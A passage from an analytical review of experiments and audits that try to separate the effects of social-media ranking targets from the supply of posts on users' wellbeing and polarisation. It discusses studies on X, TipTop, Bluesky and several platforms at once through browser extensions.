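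A chronological feed may give more space to accounts that upset some users. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, news organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% of those in the ranked feed, while the ranking favoured entertainment accounts. A user who finds the news upsetting might therefore feel worse with the chronological feed. If the ranked feed harms the same user in another way, such as by keeping them up late, the two effects could cancel out, and the experiment would find no difference even though both feeds harm the user.

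The supply changes too, because X's "Following" feed leaves out accounts the user does not follow. The experiment therefore measures:

difference = Y(engagement, all posts) − Y(chronological, followed accounts)

This is not the target effect, because the second term in each bracket differs. Adding and subtracting a feed that ranks only followed accounts by engagement splits it into two parts:

supply effect = Y(engagement, all posts) − Y(engagement, followed accounts)

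target effect = Y(engagement, followed accounts) − Y(chronological, followed accounts)

In a hypothetical example, wellbeing is 0 with the chronological feed, −0.03 SD with followed accounts ranked by engagement, and −0.10 SD with the full ranked feed. An experiment comparing only the first and last feeds would measure the total effect of −0.10. Of this, −0.03 comes from changing the target while the available posts stay the same, and −0.07 comes from adding posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. A third group using the middle feed would separate the two effects, but X did not offer such a setting to Gauthier and colleagues.

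The same ambiguity affects their political findings. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that X's ranking promotes highly engaging political posts, which in this setting happened to be more conservative. If he is right, the same target could push users in another direction in a country with different media. Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects depend on the platform owner's preferences. The experiment replaced the whole system at once, so it cannot show whether the effects came from a neutral target applied to a supply of engaging posts that leaned conservative, or from a target with a political preference built in.

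Smaller studies sometimes give each participant both feeds in turn. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, had 243 X users spend one week on each timeline, in random order. The ranked timeline again contained less news, but from less extreme and slightly more reliable sources. Participants' perceptions of the platform barely changed. This design needs fewer participants because each person serves as their own comparison. However, people who start with the ranked timeline may follow new accounts that then appear in their chronological week, which makes the two feeds look more alike than they are. A week is also too short for the GAD-7, which asks about anxiety symptoms over the previous two weeks.

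### Replacing the ranking with random posts

A random feed does not depend on which accounts a user follows. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) tested one on "TipTop", a pseudonym for a TikTok-like Indian platform with about 200 million users. Starting in February 2023, 2 million randomly chosen users received a random feed instead of their personalised ranking, while another 6 million kept the ranking as a control group. Kalra analysed 231,814 users from both groups, all of whom used the Hindi version and had been active in December 2022. They had accepted such tests in the terms of service but did not know they were in one, so the sample is not made up of research volunteers.

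TipTop is useful for separating the effects of ranking and supply because its users rarely follow one another, so everyone's feed draws on the same posts. Since the experiment affected only 1% of users, creators had no reason to change what they posted. The ranking therefore changed while the supply stayed much the same, which the chronological experiment on X could not achieve.

TipTop's system stores each user's tastes as a list of numbers, learned from past behaviour, and matches them against similar numbers for each post. Kalra replaced the treated users' lists with random numbers close to the platform average, so these users apparently received something like an average user's feed rather than a fully random one. That feed was still shaped by what the average person engages with, so the experiment removed personalisation more than it removed the engagement target. The paper describes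 the posts as a random draw from everything in the user's language, but Kalra's registration of the trial, *Algorithmic Drivers of Behavior on Social Media*, describes them as coming from a set of "candidate" posts. This difference matters to anyone copying the design, because generating candidates is already a form of selection.

In the first month, treated users spent 35% less time on the platform, a drop of about 2.5 hours from nearly 7. They viewed 14% fewer posts and 27% fewer toxic ones, meaning posts that Google's Perspective software rated as likely to drive people out of a discussion. These figures imply that roughly half of the fall in toxic views came from seeing fewer posts and half from a less toxic mix. Kalra has since put more weight on the fall in posts viewed. The abstract of a talk, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (2026), attributes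 the decline in toxic views mainly to reduced use by people with a strong interest in toxic posts.

The average combines opposite effects on different users. Among users who had previously seen the most toxic content, the control group viewed 38 toxic posts in the month and the treated group viewed 49% fewer. Among those who had seen the least, the control group viewed 10 and the treated group 13, because personalisation had been filtering out toxic posts that the average person sees. If toxic posts lower wellbeing, the same change could help users with high previous exposure and hurt those with low exposure, so a wellbeing study would need to measure each user's exposure beforehand and report the two groups separately.

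Whether any of this affected wellbeing is still unknown. Kalra surveyed users about their mental health at the end of the 11-month experiment but left the results for later work. These would be valuable because the sample is much larger than the one on X and the supply of posts was more stable. However, they would not separate the effects of seeing different posts from those of spending a third less time on the app. Some of that time also went elsewhere, since the treated users with the most prior exposure to toxic posts reported spending more time on other platforms.

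Kalra concludes that users' tastes matter more than the ranking. Treated users shared 20% fewer toxic posts, but the number they viewed fell by more, so their rate of sharing per toxic post viewed rose by 18%. Using a model in which each user's tastes are fixed, Kalra estimates that cutting exposure to toxic content by 1% reduces sharing of it by only 0.16%.

But the model estimates those tastes from behaviour in December 2022, when everyone in the sample had already been using the personalised feed. If the ranking had helped to form a taste for toxic posts, the model would treat that taste as the user's own, much as a chronological feed on X still shows accounts that the ranking introduced. Assigning newcomers to a ranked or random feed from their first day would help to separate the tastes they arrived with from those the ranking formed, but Kalra's sample excluded anyone who joined after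 the experiment began.

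## Checking whether the ranking selects what users say they want

An audit is quicker than the experiments in the previous section, which changed people's feeds and waited to see whether their answers shifted. Researchers collect the posts that a ranking would show a user and those that an alternative would have shown, then ask the user about both. This directly tests the worry behind Kleinberg and colleagues' model of inconsistent preferences, that a feed built to maximise engagement gives people posts they would rather not see.

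### Two sets of ten tweets

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023 with 806 US users, some of whom took part several times. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and hid them so that participants couldn't read them before rating them. At the same moment, the team fetched the ten newest tweets from the chronological feed. On average, 2.35 tweets appeared in both feeds, so each participant rated about 18 different tweets, shuffled together. For each tweet, they said how the author seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel, whether it was political and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

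The ranked tweets left readers happier, by 0.12 SD, but also angrier, by 0.27 SD. Users' average ratings differ little from one another, so 0.27 SD is only about a tenth of a point on the survey's anger scale, which runs from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). The team had expected the ranked tweets to make people happier and less angry, reasoning that pleasant feeds bring users back.

Participants wanted 65% of the ranked tweets and 63% of the chronological ones, a difference of 0.06 SD, so engagement ranking was slightly better overall at selecting what users said they wanted. It was worse for political tweets. Participants did not want 22% of the political tweets in the ranked feed, compared with 16% in the chronological feed, and they rated the ranked ones 0.18 SD lower on average. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 44% of the ranked political tweets and 37% of the chronological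 ones.

The optimisation target may not explain all of this, because the supply differed too. Of the chronological tweets, 69% were written by accounts that participants followed, compared with 57% of the ranked ones. The first figure is presumably below 100% because followed accounts retweet other people. Milli and colleagues report no separate results for followed accounts, so readers have to work out how much the extra supply could explain.

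On the same 0 to 4 scale, the anger that authors expressed averaged 0.35 in the chronological feed and 0.55 in the ranked feed. If tweets from followed accounts averaged 0.35 in both feeds, the 43% of the ranked feed that came from other accounts would need to average about 0.8 to produce the whole difference. That is quite possible, since political tweets in the chronological feed averaged 1.13. The audit shows that Twitter's system as a whole selected angrier tweets, but it can't show that the system would have done so if it had chosen only from followed accounts.

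The target may not have been pure engagement either. Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, wrote 1,387 of the ranked tweets (roughly 8%) but only 151 of the chronological ones. During the study, the news site Platformer alleged that Twitter had added code to boost Musk's tweets, which Musk denied.

Counting only accounts the user follows keeps the supply closer to constant. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, did this for political leaning. Among 51 far-left participants, the ranking amplified tweets from the far-left accounts they followed by about 22% (95% range 5% to 43%). So Twitter's ranking selected by political leaning even among accounts people had chosen to follow, but this result doesn't measure their mood.

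### Re-ranking the same tweets by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also tried stated preference as the target. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. People wanted nearly two-thirds of the tweets, so a typical user had about 11 wanted tweets for ten places. The selection therefore mostly removed tweets that people didn't want or were indifferent to.

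The table compares this feed with the engagement ranking. The middle column roughly estimates the results for ten tweets picked at random from the same pool. The estimate assumes that tweets found in both feeds were typical, which puts a random pick about halfway between the two feeds.

| Difference from the chronological feed, in SDs | Engagement ranking | Random pick from the pool | Stated-preference ranking |
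|---|---|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.24 | +0.11 |
| Author is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.13 | +0.10 |
| Reader feels sad | +0.09 | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Reader feels anxious | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.08 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.44 |

Stated-preference ranking reduced every negative feeling compared with engagement ranking. But a random pick is the better comparison for isolating the effect of the target, because both methods choose from the same tweets. Compared with the random pick, stated-preference ranking barely changed how angry readers felt and did no better on sadness or anxiety. Its clear benefit was that readers felt happier. People seem to have asked for tweets that cheered them up without rejecting the ones that worried them.

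A drawback of the stated-preference feed was that it had the highest share of like-minded political content of the three feeds. It was less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side made up 33% of political tweets, compared with 34% under engagement ranking.

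Milli and colleagues removed most of this problem by taking half a point off any hostile tweet, which is never enough to rank an unwanted tweet above a wanted one. Attacks on the other side fell to 17% of political tweets, and users rated the feed as highly as before. A real platform could choose from far more than 18 tweets, including civil ones from the other side, which may have been scarce here because half the pool was chosen by engagement. The increase in like-minded content might therefore be smaller in practice, but this exercise can't show whether it would be.

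### Comparing the values in posts with the values people hold

Someone can want to see a tweet and still dislike how their feed is changing. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, therefore asked people about their values rather than about individual posts. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and societal security. In September and October 2024, 715 US users of X reported their own values and installed an extension that collected their ranked and chronological feeds. A language model trained on human ratings then scored the values each post expressed.

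For each value, the team estimated whether expressing it made a post more likely to reach the ranked feed. They counted only posts from accounts the user followed, which largely avoids the supply problem in the Twitter audit. The ranking favoured posts expressing rule conformity, societal security and tradition, and demoted posts expressing caring, dependability and concern for nature.

The team then used a rank correlation to compare each participant's ordering of the 19 values with the ordering in the posts. A score of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means they are reversed, and 0 means they are unrelated. Posts from followed accounts scored 0.30, so people tend to follow accounts that share their values. The posts that the ranking amplified scored −0.15, which means they had a slight tendency to express the values participants ranked lower, even though the system is meant to learn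 what people care about.

| Correlation with the participant's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the ranking amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the participant liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the participant reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the participant replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

A replication found a similar gap between the parties, with −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. This gap could arise even if X treats the two parties the same. Epstein and colleagues appear to compare everyone with the same 19 amplification estimates. If so, a single ranking that favours tradition and security would suit Republicans' values better.

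Their own explanation focuses on replies. People like and repost what matches their values, but they also reply to posts to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, yet code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with conservative posts may lead the system to show more of them, and then argue with those too.

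This account fits the data, but the evidence on replies is limited. The team recorded 961 engagements from 149 participants, which implies only about 65 replies, split between two parties. They say that future work must test the mechanism causally. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, offers some support in a response that appears in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", meaning posts designed to provoke anger, and that X had recently multiplied the predictor's weight by 15 for friends' posts. He said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If he is right, changing the weights reduced ragebait without removing any posts, and an audit can't provide that kind of evidence.

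In the paper's data, likes and reposts far outnumbered replies and mostly went to posts that matched people's values. This suggests that users were not more likely to engage with content they disagreed with, although Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* summarises the finding that way. If Epstein and colleagues are right, the problem is the weight that X gave to replies, which were rare.

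### Body-positive users and weight-loss videos

Neither audit looked at content with an obvious route to poor mental health. Hannah Solheim, an economist at MIT, and Nancy Wang of Columbia University are studying one such case on TikTok. They registered a field experiment, *Social Media, Body Image, and Economic Decisions* (Solheim and Wang, 2024), with a planned sample of 875 young women. They would randomly assign half to watch creators of particular body sizes (plus-sized, according to their project summary) and the rest to two control groups, then survey everyone over eight weeks.

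In the registration of a follow-up study, *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media*, Solheim and Wang (2026) report that social media algorithms suggest more weight-loss content to users who show an interest in body positivity. They don't give the size of the increase. A likely explanation is that the same people watch both kinds of video, so a system that predicts watching treats the two as one interest. A user who wants body-positivity videos but no weight-loss videos can't easily show that through watch time.

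The follow-up is a lab experiment with at least 1,000 women aged 18 to 26. Participants first state how much they would pay to exclude certain types of video, including weight-loss and body-positive ones. The researchers carry out a small fraction of these choices, which gives people a reason to answer honestly. Each participant then spends ten minutes with a stream of up to 40 videos, which she can skip or replay. One stream contains only neutral videos, a second adds body-positive videos, a third adds weight-loss videos, and the last mixes several types. Afterwards the researchers measure mood and body appreciation.

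The videos play in random order, so no ranking is optimising for attention. Comparing the weight-loss stream with the neutral one therefore measures the effect of content supply, and Solheim and Wang expect to be able to detect a difference of 0.2 SD. The mixed stream, shown to 55% of participants, tests whether women who would pay to avoid weight-loss videos skip them. If they keep watching, a system trained on watch time would keep recommending videos that its users would pay to remove.

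Neither registration reports wellbeing results. Once there are results, multiplying the effect of ten minutes in the lab by the number of extra weight-loss videos on TikTok would still give only a crude estimate of the harm, because the hundredth video may do more or less damage than the first. Asking about weight-loss videos just before showing them may also make participants unusually alert to them.

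### From ratings to wellbeing

An audit measures what a ranking selects and how people immediately respond to it. Inferring a change in wellbeing from those measurements requires several more assumptions. Participants in the Twitter audit had to consider every tweet, whereas in ordinary use they might scroll past most tweets and dwell on a few. The small rise in anger could also fade within minutes or build up over months. Gauthier and colleagues found no detectable change in life satisfaction after seven weeks on X, but this and Milli and colleagues' result could both be true of the same feed.

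Stated preferences have their own biases. Respondents may give the answer that makes them look good, or answer carelessly by the eighteenth tweet. Question order may also affect their answers. For each tweet, Milli and colleagues asked last whether participants wanted to see it. For political tweets only, the earlier questions included whether the author was hostile and how the tweet made participants feel about each side. Some people who had just called a tweet hostile may have been reluctant to ask for more like it. Since the ranked feed contained more hostile political tweets, this could account for part of the 0.18 SD drop. A future audit could test this by asking half the participants for their preference first.

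Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour over survey answers for these reasons, but the answers are still informative. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention. We wouldn't expect that if people were only saying what sounded respectable, though better retention doesn't show that users are better off.

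The wording of the question determines which preference a study measures. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults clearly distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts that an ideal feed should prioritise. They judged feeds as a whole, weighing the balance of perspectives, and some of their reasons concerned what other people should see. Rating tweets one at a time doesn't capture that balance, and respondents may answer "no" to a tweet they enjoyed because they think it is bad for the public.

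Researchers can instead ask people to design the whole feed. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), researchers let users weight Schwartz's values and re-ranked their feeds to match. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from engagement-driven ones. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could become "value echo chambers", a drawback similar to the one Milli and colleagues found.

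## Changing the ranking target while the posts stay the same

Platforms offer the chronological feed ready-made, so experiments that rely on it change several things besides the ranking target. Researchers have more control over what else changes when they write their own ranking, and they now have two ways to do so without a platform's help.

### Two ways to install a different ranking

One way is to use an open network such as Bluesky, which publishes all public posts, comments and likes in a live stream (the "firehose") and lets anyone build a feed that other people can use inside the ordinary app. A research team can therefore collect, shortlist, score and deliver the posts itself, so it controls every stage and knows what each feed left out. However, the team's "engagement ranking" only imitates those used by X or Facebook.

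The other way to change the ranking is with a browser extension. When a participant opens X on a computer, the extension intercepts the batch of posts X sends and passes it to the researchers' server, which returns the posts in a new order before the page displays them. Participants keep their own accounts and friends. In the largest experiment of this kind, the control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, and the server held every batch for half a second so that no group's feed felt slower than another's.

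The platform still chooses which posts an extension re-orders, though. If X has narrowed thousands of posts to 50 by predicted engagement, re-ordering those 50 leaves most of X's selection in place. The method also works only in browsers, while most people use social media on their phones.

Re-ordering a batch changes which posts people see only if they stop before the end. A referee raised this point in the review file for Brady's Bluesky experiment, described below, noting that a user who viewed all 100 posts in a pool would see the same content under every ranking. With batches of 50, someone who reads ten posts per visit may see a different ten when the ranking changes, while someone who always reads to the bottom sees the same 50 in another order. The heaviest scrollers could therefore receive the weakest treatment, even though they might seem the most exposed to a ranking.

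### Three rankings on Bluesky

In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,000 active US Bluesky users to an engagement ranking, a chronological feed or a "diversified extremity" ranking for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The diversified ranking also used predicted engagement, but for posts on political or social issues it penalised toxic language and authors who had posted more than five times in a day, and rewarded constructive argument.

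The penalties could be mild. In a pilot, the team multiplied the natural logarithm of a post's likes by a number between 0.965, for a wholly toxic post, and 1.02, for a wholly constructive one. A wholly toxic post with 1,000 likes would rank level with an unadjusted post with about 785 likes. Even so, the toxic share of the top 250 posts fell from 4.3% under engagement ranking to 2.8%.

The three groups' feeds drew on the same supply of posts only if the supply is counted before any shortlisting. All the feeds started from the firehose, minus spam, hate speech, pornography and posts not in English. For the engagement and diversified feeds, the team shortlisted the posts that had drawn the most engagement over the past day and week, then picked those most similar to posts the participant had engaged with before. The chronological feed sampled the general stream instead. This difference showed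 in the hashtags, which came mostly from Bluesky's art and book communities in the two engagement-based feeds and were more political in the chronological feed.

Comparing the engagement and diversified feeds comes close to isolating the effect of scoring. The two feeds may also differ in a final step that gives half the places to accounts the participant follows, which the supplement describes only for the diversified feed. This could matter because posts from accounts the participant didn't follow were more toxic, with a peak of 15.8% against 10.0% for followed accounts. The engagement and chronological feeds differ in both shortlisting and scoring. Shortlisting by engagement is part of pursuing an engagement target, so comparing these feeds still gives a reasonable estimate of how the target affects exposure, but it can't show which stage was responsible.

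The largest differences were in moral outrage and political content. According to Northwestern University, the engagement feed contained roughly 37% more of these than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. The team did not change the ranking target between these periods, but the supply of posts changed a great deal. Daily posts, likes and follows on Bluesky grew more than tenfold between August and December. In a sample of 2,862 accounts, those that had joined since the start of September expressed 0.29 SD more moral outrage than older ones, but were no more toxic.

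Target and supply seem to interact, at least for exposure, because the same ranking amplified outrage more once people were posting more of it. However, users may also have become keener to engage with political posts after the election, which would have changed the shortlist even if the posts had stayed the same. The experiment can't separate these explanations because both changes happened to everyone at once.

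The diversified ranking showed less toxic and outraged content than the engagement ranking, but also slightly less constructive content, which it was supposed to reward. Brady and colleagues traced this to two causes. About 10% of the posts classified as constructive also expressed moral outrage, so an engagement ranking promoted them anyway. And the most prolific users wrote more constructive posts and more toxic posts than other people did, so penalising those users removed both kinds. Anyone who changes a ranking formula needs to measure the resulting feed, because they can't reliably predict what people will see from the weights alone.

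Before the election, participants with the engagement feed estimated the share of toxic posts on Bluesky to be 3.75 percentage points lower than the chronological group did, although their own feeds contained more of them. They also thought other people were less tolerant of toxic political posts, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale both before and after the election. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that users "underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts", but the supplement's figures show the opposite. The engagement group underestimated other people's tolerance by about 3 points, while the chronological group slightly overestimated it. Wellbeing studies should record exposure directly, because people who see more of something in their feeds can think it is less common on the platform.

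After the election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed. The enjoyment questions asked whether using the platform was "positive and fulfilling" and whether people intended to keep using it. The experiment has the cleanest control of the ranking, but none of its weekly questions measured wellbeing, so it doesn't show how the ranking affected people's lives outside the app.

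The engagement feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. This null result is weaker evidence because all participants were told to log in twice a day and engage at least three times a week. Those rules kept people in the study, but they may have reduced differences that would have appeared if participants had been free to use the feed less or stop. They also limit how much the ranking could affect wellbeing by changing the time people spent on the feed.

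Among the 1,834 participants who ever opened their assigned feed, 21.8% of the chronological group dropped out, as did 19.7% of the engagement group and 17.2% of the diversified group. These differences could be due to chance, but a referee noted that they fit Meta's finding that people use a chronological feed less. The referee also believed that the team had not preregistered its rule for excluding inactive participants. Brady and colleagues report that their conclusions hold under looser exclusion rules.

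### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change the feeds of US adults on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They analysed 9,386 people, a sample that cost over $400,000 to recruit. A control group of 2,729 kept the platforms' own rankings, and the rest received one of five alternatives. All five aimed to promote constructive content, but only two did so purely by re-ordering posts:

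- **Uprank Bridging** sorted posts and comments by the average of six scores from Google's Perspective software, for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** used the same average but subtracted scores for qualities such as insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of the posts with others, many of which defied expectations about Democrats or Republicans.
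- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both parties would value.
- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed.

In the last three groups, the supply of posts changed along with the ranking. Averaging all five groups, as the team had planned, is therefore a good test of whether well-informed researchers can improve a feed, but a poor test of whether the target matters when the posts stay the same.

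The two re-ordering treatments moved the average post by about 30% of the batch's length, or 15 places in a batch of 50 on X. Advertisements and posts without text stayed where they were. The team dropped a seventh score, for nuance, after finding that it mostly measured the length of a comment. The other six may also be flawed, in which case the treatments would have ranked posts by something other than what the scores' names suggest.

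The team measured wellbeing with the WHO-5, a questionnaire on how often in the past two weeks people have felt cheerful, calm and active, woken up rested and found their days interesting. Participants answered it when they signed up, in the week before the election and in the week before the January inauguration. The re-ordering had been running for up to eight weeks by the first follow-up, so the two weeks the questionnaire covered fell entirely within the treatment. To measure experience on the platforms, the team asked about meaningful connections, learning something useful, upsetting events and content that was bad for the world.

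| Ranking | Change to the posts | Wellbeing, in SDs (95% range) | Experience on the platforms, in SDs (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Re-ordered only | −0.006 (−0.061 to 0.049) | −0.025 (−0.062 to 0.012) |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Re-ordered only | +0.003 (−0.050 to 0.056) | −0.016 (−0.053 to 0.021) |
| Both of the above | Re-ordered only | −0.001 (−0.046 to 0.044) | −0.021 (−0.050 to 0.008) |
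| Challenging Stereotypes | Some replaced | +0.013 (−0.042 to 0.068) | −0.064 (−0.097 to −0.031) |
| Diverse Approval | Some replaced or added | −0.013 (−0.068 to 0.042) | −0.010 (−0.045 to 0.025) |
| Add News | Some added | −0.016 (−0.071 to 0.039) | −0.068 (−0.103 to −0.033) |
| All five | Mixed | −0.003 (−0.040 to 0.034) | −0.038 (−0.062 to −0.014) |

The ranges come from the published standard errors. Positive numbers are improvements, assuming the WHO-5 was scored in the usual way. No ranking detectably changed wellbeing. The data from the two re-ordering groups together are hard to reconcile with an average improvement of more than about 0.04 SD.

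That limit applies only to the treatment people received, which was small. Participants spent an average of about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms in the browser, apparently counting days when they did not visit. Just over half said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. For someone who spent 90 minutes a day on social media, 8.5 of them in the altered feeds, the experiment changed less than a tenth of that time. If benefits rise in proportion to the share of time affected, a ranking that would improve wellbeing by 0.10 SD when applied everywhere would improve it by less than 0.01 SD here. An experiment would need standard errors several times smaller to detect that.

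Only 53% of the sample answered a follow-up survey, though the response rate was similar in every group. The null result is still more informative than most because the experiment lasted for months and used a questionnaire suited to its timing. It suggests that re-ordering desktop feeds alone won't make people noticeably happier, but it doesn't show what would happen if a platform replaced its ranking target on phones as well.

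The slightly worse experience came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing, that posts contradicting people's preconceptions can be unpleasant, and that posts from unfamiliar accounts may have pushed out ones that people valued. The team adds in a post on the project's blog, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, that it had no real opportunity to test the rankings on users first. Re-ordering the existing posts had no clear effect on experience, which is consistent with the supply being the problem. Diverse Approval complicates that explanation because it also brought in outside posts, apparently without making the experience worse.

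Averaged across the five rankings, political polarisation fell slightly, by 0.027 SD, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The two re-ordering treatments reduced polarisation by 0.015 SD without the toxicity penalty and by 0.042 SD with it. Only the larger reduction was statistically significant, but the two did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not establish that demoting hostile posts increased the effect.

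The five rankings together reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20, but increased it on X by 0.32. Re-ordering with the toxicity penalty raised time on X by 0.48 minutes a day, about 16%. Re-ordering could not have done this if X's ranking had already been maximising time in the browser. People may have scrolled further to find the posts they had come for, but they also liked, shared and commented more, which is some evidence against that explanation. Kleinberg and colleagues use a model to show that extra time is a poor sign of benefit in either case.

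### Raising and lowering hostile posts on X

Stray and colleagues built on an earlier experiment, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025). Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to identify posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, an extension showed some of their 1,256 volunteers fewer of these posts and others more.

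Feelings towards the opposing party became about two degrees warmer with less exposure to hostility and about two degrees colder with more. Walter Quattrociocchi, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, says this is roughly three years' worth of ordinary change. He thinks Meta's experiments may have found nothing partly because they changed how much people saw from each political side, while this one changed how much hostility they saw. Testing both directions makes the result more convincing, because a side effect of using the extension would be unlikely to warm one group and cool the other.

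The experiment came closer to measuring wellbeing than most political studies because participants also reported their emotions. More exposure to hostile posts immediately increased negative feelings such as anger and sadness, though these are moods during use rather than wellbeing over weeks.

Stray and colleagues tried to measure both. People completed the WHO-5 outside their feeds, and a question in the feed asked whether reading the platform that day had made them feel angry, sad or disgusted. They found no effect on either measure, but the in-feed estimate is very imprecise. It is based on 2,297 answers, and its 95% range runs from about −0.57 to 0.54, apparently in points on a five-point scale. In the Twitter audit, engagement ranking raised readers' anger by only about a tenth of a point, which is too small an effect for this question to have detected. The two experiments are therefore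 compatible, and demoting a post may well spare its reader some anger without improving their wellbeing over the month.

Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that the volunteers were also unusual because they used X in a browser and agreed to let researchers alter their feeds. No one has yet used the method to target wellbeing directly, but Martin Saveski, one of the researchers, told the journalist Simon Makin that it could be applied to wellbeing and mental health.

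### When demoting a post amounts to removing it

Piccardi's extension, the diversified ranking on Bluesky and the toxicity penalty in Stray's experiment all ranked some posts lower because of their content, so each may have acted partly as a filter.

Suppose X sends a batch of 50 posts, five of them hostile, and the user reads the first 20. X's own order places three of the hostile posts among those 20. Researchers then move all five to the bottom and leave the rest in order, so the user now reads 20 posts with no hostile ones. If a moderator had deleted the five posts instead, the user would have read exactly the same 20. In the notation used earlier, for anyone who stops before the demoted posts:

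Y(engagement with demotion, s) = Y(engagement, s without hostile posts)

Users would have the same experience under the new target on the left side as under the new supply on the right, so a questionnaire couldn't be used to distinguish them. An experiment that demotes hostile posts this strongly therefore measures the supply effect under engagement ranking, even though it never deletes anything. In this respect it is similar to the experiment that hid toxic posts outright.

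The example also shows how demotion can exaggerate the target's role. If the 50 posts were in random order, the first 20 would contain two hostile posts on average. X's ranking put three there, so the ranking accounts for one and the batch's contents account for the other two. Demotion removes all three. If each does equal harm, only a third of the benefit comes from undoing the ranking's preference, and the rest comes from filtering. This split covers only the final ordering, since engagement may also have helped to put five hostile posts in the batch.

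A gentler penalty is harder to classify. The ranking in the Bluesky pilot weighed toxicity against popularity, so a toxic post could still rank highly if it had enough likes. As researchers increase the penalty, fewer toxic posts rank highly, and the ranking gradually becomes a filter. Rewarding good posts raises the same problem, because a batch has only so many top places and posts that score highly for respect and compassion are rarely insulting. Uprank Bridging therefore probably pushed hostile posts down without scoring them for hostility.

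If a new ranking works only by removing hostile posts, it should not help people whose feeds had hardly any to begin with. If those people benefit as much as everyone else, something else must be responsible. Stray and colleagues registered a plan to compare participants by their earlier exposure to toxic content, but have not yet published the results.

Piccardi's result is strong evidence that seeing hostile posts changes how people feel about their opponents, but on its own it doesn't show that optimising for engagement was at fault. That would also require evidence that X's ranking shows more of those posts than an alternative would, as Milli and colleagues found for Twitter in 2023.

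The Bluesky experiment comparing the engagement and chronological feeds comes closest to changing the target without reference to harm, but it did not measure wellbeing. Stray and colleagues measured wellbeing, but every ranking they tested selected posts by their content.

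## Changing the posts while the ranking stays the same

Demoting hostile posts strongly enough amounts to filtering them, so researchers can also filter posts directly and leave the ranking alone. They usually do this with a browser extension again, which receives the feed in the platform's order, hides one kind of post and moves up the posts below. If the system scores each post independently, the user sees what they would have seen if the hidden posts had never been in the supply.

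Filtering the posts while still ranking for engagement lets us compare Y(engagement, existing posts) with Y(engagement, filtered posts). The difference is the supply effect under the platform's current target. Posts hidden from a participant remain visible to everyone else, including the participant's friends.

In an early experiment of this kind, Facebook withheld some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 users for a week in January 2012. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports that people who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words in their own, and people who saw fewer negative posts used fewer negative words. The largest effects were about 0.02 SD, or roughly one word in a thousand, and word choice is a weak measure of mood. The study is now better known for the dispute over whether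 users had consented, the subject of the *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that PNAS attached to the paper.

### Toxic posts and engagement

For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through Twitter advertisements. Their browser extension recorded each person's activity for two weeks. It then began, without notice, to hide toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for 391 participants chosen at random.

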